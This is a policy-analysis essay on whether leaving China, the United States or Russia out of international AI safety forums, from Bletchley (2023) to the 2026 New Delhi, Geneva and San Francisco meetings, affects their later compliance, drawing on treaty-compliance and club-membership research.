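# Leaving rivals out of AI norm-setting forums, and whether they comply later

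## What counts as leaving a rival out, and what counts as later compliance?

International governance of artificial intelligence consists mostly of norms, which are shared standards of proper conduct for states or companies. Most are not legally binding. Governments negotiate them in standing bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD, and at summits that one government hosts for the purpose. A host that wants strong rules has to decide whether to invite its rivals. If a Western host invites China, it may have to weaken the text until China can accept it. If it leaves China out and works only with like-minded states, meaning governments that already share the main aims of the proposed rule, it may get a stronger text that China ignores. A Chinese host faces the same choice about the United States.

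Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the former British prime minister Liz Truss wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, urging him to reconsider China's invitation and to work with allies. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Truss argued that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to whatever the summit agreed. CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit* reports that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation on the ground that governments could not deal with AI risks effectively without China. Truss's prediction about compliance and Cleverly's claim about whose conduct matters could both be right, and neither settles whether leaving China out would have made its later conduct better or worse.

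The choice of whether to include rivals has come up again. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news article recounting a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" but says its task is to bridge American reservations and Chinese ambitions, which a coalition of the willing would not normally need to do.

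The planned compact is a fair example of what AI safety norms contain. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposes four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, which in practice often means testing a model before its release. And AI must be kept away from bad actors, a principle that governments would have to turn into limits on particular dangerous uses. Nearly all of this is conduct by companies, so a government complies largely by making its own companies comply. The governments of the United States and China therefore matter most. The South China Morning Post commentary ranked China second only to the United States in AI investment and development, so a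 rule that every other country obeyed would still miss the most important developers.

### Four kinds of absence

Writers on AI diplomacy use "exclusion" for several situations that have different causes and may well have different effects.

The plainest way to leave out a rival state is not to invite it. China is not a member of the G7, a club of rich countries which has no procedure for applying to join.

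Other forums are open to new members, but their entry criteria exclude a state until it makes certain domestic changes. The World Trade Organization requires a prospective member to bring key domestic economic rules into line with its own, sometimes over a phase-in period. NATO sets political and military conditions.

A state can also take part in a forum but be left out of some of its bodies or meetings. Germany and Japan belong to the United Nations and vote in its General Assembly, but the founders gave them no permanent seat on the Security Council, and neither country has managed to reverse that decision of 1944–45. Chinese officials attended both days of the Bletchley AI summit, but the hosts did not invite them to one meeting on safety and security risks, the South China Morning Post reported. This case is milder because nothing in that account suggests that delegates settled the summit's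 text at the meeting. Still, a state invited to only part of an event may not feel included. Chinese observers in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) complained, before the summit had opened, of an agenda "tinted with exclusiveness".

Finally, a state may exclude itself by declining to join when it is free to do so. The United States is a current example. It is a full member of the G20, which meets next in Miami, but President Trump rejects the global AI rules that Burnham is promoting there, according to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*. If the United States later ignores a Manchester Compact, that will not be evidence about the effects of exclusion, because nobody has shut it out.

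Exclusion by entry criteria is hard to separate from self-exclusion, because a state that could meet the criteria but considers them too demanding is both barred and unwilling. A rough test is whether the state could enter by its own decision alone, and how much it would have to give up to do so.

### Membership as a design choice

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat membership as something states choose in order to solve a problem, just as they choose voting rules or the range of issues an institution covers. They distinguish membership from the number of actors, which is a feature of the problem itself and includes everyone whose actions affect the others. On AI safety, the United States and China are among the relevant actors whether or not a host invites them. One practical reason the paper gives for wide membership is that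 excluded states "might evade or undermine the rules".

They offer three conjectures about when founders restrict membership. First, restriction should increase with the enforcement problem, meaning how much each party could gain by cheating. This is partly because it is hard to punish one member of a group without affecting the others. If two states keep a bargain and a third breaks it, the two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish the third. Second, restriction should increase when states are unsure what the others really want. A state that values the goal will meet a demanding entry requirement and a state that wants a free ride will not, so joining shows which kind of state it is. Third, membership should widen where states worry about who gains more, since a relative gain over one partner matters less in a large group and there are more trades to be made.

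All three conditions seem to hold for AI at once. A developer that skips testing may ship sooner, Washington and Beijing doubt each other's intentions, and each watches the other's relative position closely. So the framework does not settle whom an AI forum should admit, and Koremenos and colleagues did not expect their conjectures always to agree. They add that restricting membership induces good behaviour only if members can keep the benefits to themselves, a condition that deserves more attention in discussions of AI coalitions. An alliance can deny outsiders its security guarantee, but everyone benefits from a repaired ozone layer. An AI club could withhold testing methods or market access, but it could not easily stop outsiders from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe, even if they changed nothing.

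### Attendance, signature, adoption and compliance

Attending a forum means only that a state sent a delegation. Signing means that it put its name to a text. Adoption covers any formal acceptance of a norm, from signing a declaration, the lightest form, to ratifying a treaty or joining an organisation, to writing the rule into domestic law. Compliance is behaviour that matches the norm, whether or not the state has adopted it. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes the commitments states have made in AI forums as mostly soft law, which is not legally binding. A state gives up little by signing such a text, so we should expect only a loose connection between signing and compliance.

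Even for treaties, a state's formal commitment is only loosely connected to its behavior. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise, among other things, to let residents obtain foreign currency to pay for ordinary international transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, counting each country once a year. States that had not accepted the article kept payments free of restrictions in 420 of 1,746 country-years, or 24 percent. States that had accepted it imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354, or 26 percent.

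Some parties to treaties cheat on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use these cases in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* to argue against the view that states break treaties mainly through confusion or lack of capacity.

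A non-party, a state that has not joined the treaty, can appear to comply with a norm that had no influence on it. For example, a government outside an AI agreement might require testing only because its own officials fear an accident.

### Why the record is hard to read

If a host leaves China out of a forum and China later ignores the rules, it is hard to tell whether the exclusion was the cause. The host probably left China out because it expected China to disagree, and China might have ignored the rules even if it had taken part, which nobody can test. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which doctors let people choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards doesn't show whether the drug works. Forums have the same selection problem, except that the host does some of the choosing.

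States also choose which rules to accept, so a good compliance record is much less impressive than it looks. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments choose treaties in much the same way and rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. Downs and colleagues use the term "depth" for the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union,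 looked demanding but allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

They support this argument with a simple model of a tariff treaty. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each would gain by cheating, but the other can punish it by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A treaty that everyone obeys without any enforcement is therefore quite likely to be shallow.

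If a host invites a rival and the resulting text requires only what the rival would have done anyway, the rival's perfect compliance afterwards doesn't show that the invitation changed its behavior. Downs and colleagues consider restricting a regime to states that will seldom need to break its rules, so that the members can set and enforce deeper ones. They ask whether states must trade depth against breadth, the number of states a rule covers, and answer, "We do not know."

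Researchers dispute how much of the compliance in the IMF data comes from selection. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein pointed out that the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent over the last few years before signing. The IMF generally pressed members to lift their restrictions before they signed. After correcting statistically for unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

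Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They put von Stein's revised estimate at 13 points and traced most of the gap to other modelling choices. For a country one year past its last restriction, adding the selection correction lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can match countries only on measured traits, and von Stein's worry was about unmeasured ones. Their better argument is that a government that cleans up its policy in order to sign may be complying early because of the treaty, in which case the fall in restrictions before signature is part of the treaty's effect. The same question would arise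 if China tightened its testing rules while seeking entry to an AI body with strict criteria.

Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are. States that sign human rights treaties are more likely than others to commit abuses. The Washington Monthly describes work by the political scientist Yonatan Lupu that attributes this largely to which states sign. For AI forums, counting what rivals did afterwards will probably tend to favour inclusion, because hosts invite the more agreeable rivals, who then help to soften the text. Counting what members did will probably tend to favour the small club, because its members were willing from the start.

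Three kinds of comparison reduce the problem. First, researchers can compare two forums that cover the same issue with different members, as with the competing conventions on cybercrime, to see which rules the absent powers came to follow, though the texts also differ. Second, they can compare the same state before and after admission, as with China and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other conditions may change between the two periods, and if Simmons and Hopkins are right about early compliance, the "before" period has to begin well ahead of the date of entry. Third, they can compare how different states responded to one regime, such as the powers that stayed outside the landmine treaty, to see whether some moved towards its rules while others did not, and how else those states differed.

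## Who was in the room when AI norms were written?

Governments have agreed on about a dozen joint texts on AI since 2023, and China, the United States and Russia are each missing from some. Lists of signatories do not show whether a missing state was shut out or declined to sign, so readers also need the history of each meeting.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain limited the first AI Safety Summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented there, including China and the United States but not Russia.

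The countries issued the declaration on the first day, 1 November. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and write policies to match. They also said national approaches might differ, so the declaration didn't commit any country to a particular rule. Countries could sign without having attended, as New Zealand did almost a year later.

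China attended the U.K. AI Safety Summit despite apparent differences with its hosts on other issues. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) describes the opening speech by Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which some in the West were moving away from, and said every nation has the right to develop and use AI. One analyst took the second point as a reference to American limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

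The more specific text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came on the second day. It lists as participants the European Union, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The countries' governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside experts evaluate the most advanced models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where a developer would deploy the model, and to work towards shared testing methods and eventually shared standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution. The document is a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a discussion, and has no signatures or legal force.

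China is not among the participants it names, but accounts of China's role that day conflict. Sandle, Coulter and a third Reuters reporter at the summit wrote that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. When asked why he had not invited China to discuss testing, Rishi Sunak replied that including Chinese officials in part of the event had been the correct decision. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) quoted the Chinese science ministry as saying that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. He had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said on television that like-minded countries would hold some sessions among themselves, which it might not be appropriate for China to join.

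Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, goes further and counts China among the governments that signed a commitment to testing before release. This looks like a mistake, because the British statement does not name China and Reuters reported that China did not back the agreement. The paper is more useful on the closed final session. Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment at the time, and the think tank attended the session. Sunak, the American vice president, the president of the European Commission and the Italian prime minister met company heads and a few civil society groups there. They discussed, among other things, how best to engage China.

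The exclusion at Bletchley was more serious than the South China Morning Post's account suggested, because the like-minded governments produced a text of their own. It is unclear whether China turned the testing agreement down or never had the chance to join it. Reuters described it as a proposal to which China had not agreed, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. Reuters' wording suggests that Chinese officials at least saw the proposal, but Sunak's answer suggests that the hosts did not want them in the discussion. If China did refuse, it was partly responsible for its own exclusion.

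### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit. Leaders met online on 21 May, and ministers met in Seoul on 22 May. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts again invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories for each day. The leaders' declaration names the same ten countries and the European Union as the Bletchley testing statement. The leaders promised to protect democratic values and to support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. In an annex, they said they intended to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

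The next day 27 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial statement that was more concrete than anything China had signed at Bletchley. The ministers agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which an AI model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They gave help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight as examples of such risks.

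Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists China among the governments attending that day and the Chinese company Tencent among the firms, but does not list China among the adopters. The Independent also reported that China took part in the talks without signing. Two other Bletchley countries, Brazil and Ireland, are missing from the Seoul statement. Neither is on Japan's list of main participants, so they may not have sent anyone, and China is the only one of the three known to have attended without signing.

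China's reasons are not on record. It may have objected to the ministers' endorsement of outside evaluation of frontier models and a special role for AI safety institutes. It may also have objected to the procedure. The ministers described their task as finding practical steps to carry out priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, at a meeting that had not included China, so China was being asked to help implement other governments' agenda. Because the invitation was only partial, Seoul is weak evidence either way on whether inviting a rival wins its support.

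### Three projects among allies

The code that the Seoul leaders endorsed came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency. The code was published two days before the Bletchley summit, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes it as voluntary guidance for companies that build advanced AI. One policymaker told CSIS that the plan was to agree on basic principles among like-minded allies and then bring in more countries. Political scientists call this approach sequential construction, in which the most willing states start and admit others as preferences converge.

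So far the G7 has not extended its outreach to China. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in its G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, and gave the heads of AI companies a working lunch with the leaders. G7 officials had updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code only a month before, yet the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

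The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the only treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven outside states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China took no part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It binds only the parties that ratify it, however, and the Biden administration's signature does not oblige the Senate to approve it.

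The network that the leaders had proposed at Seoul began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Kenya had not signed the Seoul leaders' text, so the group could admit a newcomer, but Kenya was hardly a rival. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

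China, which was left out of the network of AI safety institutes, announced a similar body around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It did so in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though CSIS cautions that the body does not work in quite the same way as the British or American ones. It is hard to say whether the network prompted this, since Chinese scientists had been asking for tighter control of advanced AI since before Bletchley.

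### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has run since 2023 alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its texts are political declarations. It is also the clearest example of great powers walking away from a forum that had admitted them.

At the first meeting, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. China and the United States did not.

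China and the United States were both invited but still declined some of the texts. China took part from the start, supported the vaguest text, and then declined two that went further. The United States supported two texts under one president and declined the next under another. This fits the warning from Downs and colleagues that a state's willingness to join depends on how much the rule requires of it, although a change of government can matter just as much.

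### Paris, February 2025

France took the opposite approach to Britain's and invited countries widely. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to what President Emmanuel Macron renamed the AI Action Summit. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories to the summit's statement: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union's commission. (CSIS counts 61.) China is on the list, but the United States, Britain and Russia are not.

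The United States and Britain refused to sign for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had also urged countries not to sign because it thought the statement was vague and unambitious.

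China's signature has to be read with some care, because China accepted no new duty to test models or restrain its companies. The signatories promised to widen access to AI, study its energy use and monitor its effects on jobs, and gave trust and safety one short paragraph. In that paragraph they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. China had declined the main ministerial text at Seoul nine months earlier, so by signing it mildly endorsed work that others had partly done without it.

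### New Delhi, February 2026

India obtained signatures that France had not. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration. The text appeared a day later than expected. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a slightly longer list, with 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The countries listed include Russia, Britain, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Later endorsements brought the total to 91.

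The governments accepted weaker wording to reach this unanimity. Their short document uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The Seoul ministers had written about thresholds for severe risk, while the New Delhi governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Companies separately committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages.

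The evidence suggests that the hosts weakened the text at least as much for the United States as for China, which had signed stronger wording in Paris and would presumably have signed it again. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, used his speech at the New Delhi summit to reject centralised oversight of AI. Both declarations cover energy and wider access to AI, which were among the themes Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. But the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to launch a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, while the New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations and emphasises respect for national sovereignty. These differences suggest why the United States found the New Delhi text acceptable.

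### The UN dialogue of July 2026

That UN dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. No government, including Russia's, could complain of being left out. The United States took part at working level, and an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" uses of AI.

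The dialogue is a forum for discussion, and states had no treaty or code to sign. During six months of preparations, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. A forum that includes every government is therefore likely to spend much of its time on access to AI, which is a reasonable concern for most of the world but not the problem the Bletchley organisers had in mind.

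Experts who spoke to Tanner and colleagues about the summer's meetings were divided. Several thought that the UN's scientific panel had moved the organisation beyond capacity-building and into safety and security, and some saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one further session, in New York in May 2027.

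### Pax Silica and Shenzhen

While the UN was bringing more countries into its discussions, the United States was forming a more selective group. Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. India joined during the New Delhi summit, which suggests that governments can easily belong to an open forum and a closed one at once. Tanner and colleagues report that the group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union.

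On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes materials, software and manufacturing know-how that hostile actors might steal or buy, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications.

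The signatories' declaration is mainly about supply-chain security, although they wrote of "Super Intelligence". They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI across industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. The last might touch on safety, but the reported terms contain nothing like the Bletchley plans for testing models or the Seoul plans for risk thresholds. The group is partly meant to reduce dependence on China and excludes China by design, so it is a poor test of whether exclusion from *safety* talks changes anyone's conduct.

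Beijing nonetheless treated it as exclusion from AI in general. The next day, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form small, closed circles. About the meeting, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication.

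The presidents held their talks in Shenzhen that same week. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Donald Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation on safety. Taken at face value, their statements reverse the positions that Western governments had assumed in 2023, when they worried about whether China would accept any rules. But Xi was endorsing a principle, and at Seoul and the military summits China had been readier to accept principles than specific commitments.

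Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the AI series, in Geneva in 2027. After New Delhi, a host would find it awkward to leave out any of the three powers. The seniority and instructions of the US delegation may well matter more than who is invited.

### How often each power was missing

The table sets out the record to early December 2026.

| Forum and text | Who took part | Left out or absent | Who accepted the text | Binding? |
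|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, Feb 2023 | Wide invitation, including China and the US | Russia, not invited | About 60 states, including China and the US | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code, Oct 2023 | G7 members | China and Russia, not members | G7 leaders | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | All present, including China and the US | No |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2 Nov 2023 | Ten countries, the EU, ten companies | China, Russia | Participants agreed; no signatures | No |
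| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China, not invited; Russia | All present, including the US | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | Bletchley guest list, including China | Russia | 27 countries and the EU; not China | No |
| Council of Europe convention, opened Sept 2024 | 46 members, the EU, 11 other states | China; Russia, expelled | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU | Yes, on those that ratify |
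| Seoul, military AI, Sept 2024 | Wide invitation, including China and the US | Russia | About 60 states, including the US; not China | No |
| Network of AI institutes, Nov 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China, Russia | All members, including the US | No |
| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | Over 100 countries | Russia not on the list | 58 states and two regional bodies; China, but not the US or Britain | No |
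| A Coruña, military AI, Feb 2026 | 85 countries, including China and the US | Russia not among the signatories | 35 states; neither China nor the US | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | Wide invitation | None of the three powers | 91 countries and organisations, including China, Russia and the US | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Nobody | Nothing to sign | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, Nov 2026 | Ten Pax Silica governments | China, Russia | All ten, including the US | Political declaration |

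Twelve of these fourteen rows concern AI norms that a government could accept or refuse. The other two are the UN dialogue, which had no text to sign, and the San Francisco Declaration, which is about supply chains. Of the twelve, China accepted four: the first military text, the Bletchley Declaration, Paris and New Delhi. It attended the meetings for the Seoul ministerial statement and the two later military texts but did not sign them. It was not part of the other five. The United States accepted ten and declined two, Paris and A Coruña, and no host excluded it from any of them. The count would be different if it included bodies that China has started, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that organization has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

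China's five exclusions were related decisions. Three of them, the Bletchley testing statement, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the network of institutes, came from nearly the same group of governments, and each built on the last. All five happened between October 2023 and November 2024, and every summit on AI norms since then has been open to China. Both American refusals came after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

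Russia was absent from nearly every forum before New Delhi. The Dutch government and the Council of Europe deliberately excluded it. The published lists for Bletchley, Seoul and Paris do not show whether the hosts did not invite Russia or Russia stayed away.

A government can refuse to sign a text and still do what it describes. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The American successor to the AI Safety Institute has also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This is close to what the like-minded governments described at Bletchley in 2023, and it has continued even though the United States has lost interest in signing declarations about it.

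## When can a small group of willing states set rules that others later accept?

The G7's plan to start among allies and add other countries later depends on outsiders changing their minds, or at least their conduct. Political scientists have given three main accounts of how this happens. In sequential construction, outsiders come to share the founders' view. A group with go-it-alone power can make staying outside so unpleasant that other states join a body they dislike. In a norm cascade, so many governments adopt a rule that the rest start to treat it as normal. A coalition can meet the conditions for one of these without meeting those for the others.

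### Starting with the strictest states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, studied the standards for admission to international organisations and the order in which members admit candidates. Most earlier research had asked why states want such organisations. Many organisations start much smaller than their designers hope they will become, and Downs and colleagues offered a reason why sensible governments might prefer to start small.

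Their model places states on a line according to how demanding a rule each would like. A state's position is its ideal point, which for pollution is the amount its government would choose to emit. Members then vote on a single level for everyone. Under simple majority voting they settle on the ideal point of the median member, who has as many members on the stricter side as on the laxer side, because that point beats any other proposal in a vote. Reluctant states that join pull the median towards themselves and so weaken the rule for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this with eleven states ordered from strictest to laxest. All eleven settle at the sixth state's ideal point, but a club of the strictest five settles at the third's.

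To see what the founders gain, suppose seven states have ideal points of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, where a lower number means the state wants its AI developers to take less risk. All seven together settle at 5. The first three alone settle at 2, and the other four do as they prefer. The table treats the rule as a ceiling on risk, so a state may be stricter than the rule requires.

| Arrangement | Rule | Sum of the seven risk levels | Least careful state |
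|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | 34 | 9 |
| All seven from the start | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| First three only | 2 | 33 | 9 |
| The states at 5, 6 and 8 come to prefer 3, and join | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| The last state comes to prefer 3 as well, and joins | 3 | 18 | 3 |

At first the small club achieves almost nothing, because its members were already careful. It lowers total risk from 34 to 33, while the weaker treaty with all seven states would have lowered it to 26. The founders gain only if other states change. If the states at 5, 6 and 8 come to prefer 3, the club can admit them by loosening its rule from 2 to 3, and the total falls to 24. If the last state never moves, the club will have six members that keep to its rule, and the seventh state will take as much risk as before.

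One objection is that the same change of heart would also have rescued the inclusive treaty. If all seven states had joined at the start and four of them later came to prefer 3, they could have voted again and tightened the rule to 3. Starting small is therefore better only if it has some other advantage. An early strict rule might be hard to undo, or exclusion might make the outsiders change their minds sooner.

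The voting rule can supply the first of these. Downs and colleagues assume a two-thirds majority, so with seven members any change needs five votes. Suppose the three founders set the rule at 2 and then admit the other four, with everyone's preferences unchanged. Five members vote to loosen it to 3, and it stays there because only four want to loosen it further. If all seven had begun with a lax rule and tightened it in small steps, they would have stopped at 6, because only four want anything stricter. The same seven states, with the same preferences, thus end up at 3 or 6 depending on who started.

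All this assumes that a state obeys when it loses a vote. A legislative district is bound by a law its representative opposed, as Gilligan points out, but a government can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and cheat. A state with an ideal point of 9 would be unlikely to join a club with a rule of 3 unless it had some other reason to.

The prospect of membership can lead outsiders to change sooner, as when IMF members lifted their payment restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Preferences on AI could also change for reasons unrelated to any club. For example, an accident might frighten a government, or testing might become cheaper. Downs and colleagues considered security the field least suited to sequential construction. That is easy to believe, since a state outside a trade club loses some sales, while a state outside a security club may conclude that the members are arming against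 it and become less willing to accept their rules.

### Does a larger group need a weaker rule?

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between depth and breadth follows from assuming that every member must accept the same level. Two states might want to clean up a shared body of water while a third does not. The third wants to keep polluting but does not want the other two to pollute more, so they gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to please it. A treaty that gives those two low limits and the third a higher one, somewhat below its current emissions, leaves all three better off.

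He supports this with a bargaining model. One state proposes whom to invite and how much each should cut its emissions. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and another state may make the next proposal. Once a treaty is in place, members punish a cheat by returning to their old emissions for a fixed time. In one example, four states each emit 1 unit when left alone and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five brings the total down to about 2.2. The reluctant fifth state cuts by only a third, to 1.34, while the proposer cuts to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each. If the four somehow commit themselves to leaving the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. The fifth state goes on emitting 2, and the three non-proposers cut only to 0.33 each, because they had accepted the deeper cuts partly in return for the fifth state's.

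Gilligan acknowledges that the fifth state in the example would do better outside the treaty than inside, since it would benefit from the others' restraint and give up nothing. It joins only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would stop the whole treaty and leave it no restraint to benefit from. An AI agreement has no such rule, so China could free-ride on a testing regime among like-minded governments.

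Historical cases still give the argument some support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies then, and its core members excluded no country for being too protectionist. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, together accounting for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Its members didn't all have to cut their consumption to the same level. By contrast, European governments did argue over breadth and depth when they planned their monetary union. A currency union has one money supply, so they discussed letting a "hard core" go first and set strict conditions on deficits and inflation for everyone else.

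AI rules include some of both kinds. Governments could quite easily agree on different deadlines for different countries, or let each country use its own testing body. They would find it harder to let one country release models that all the others considered too dangerous.

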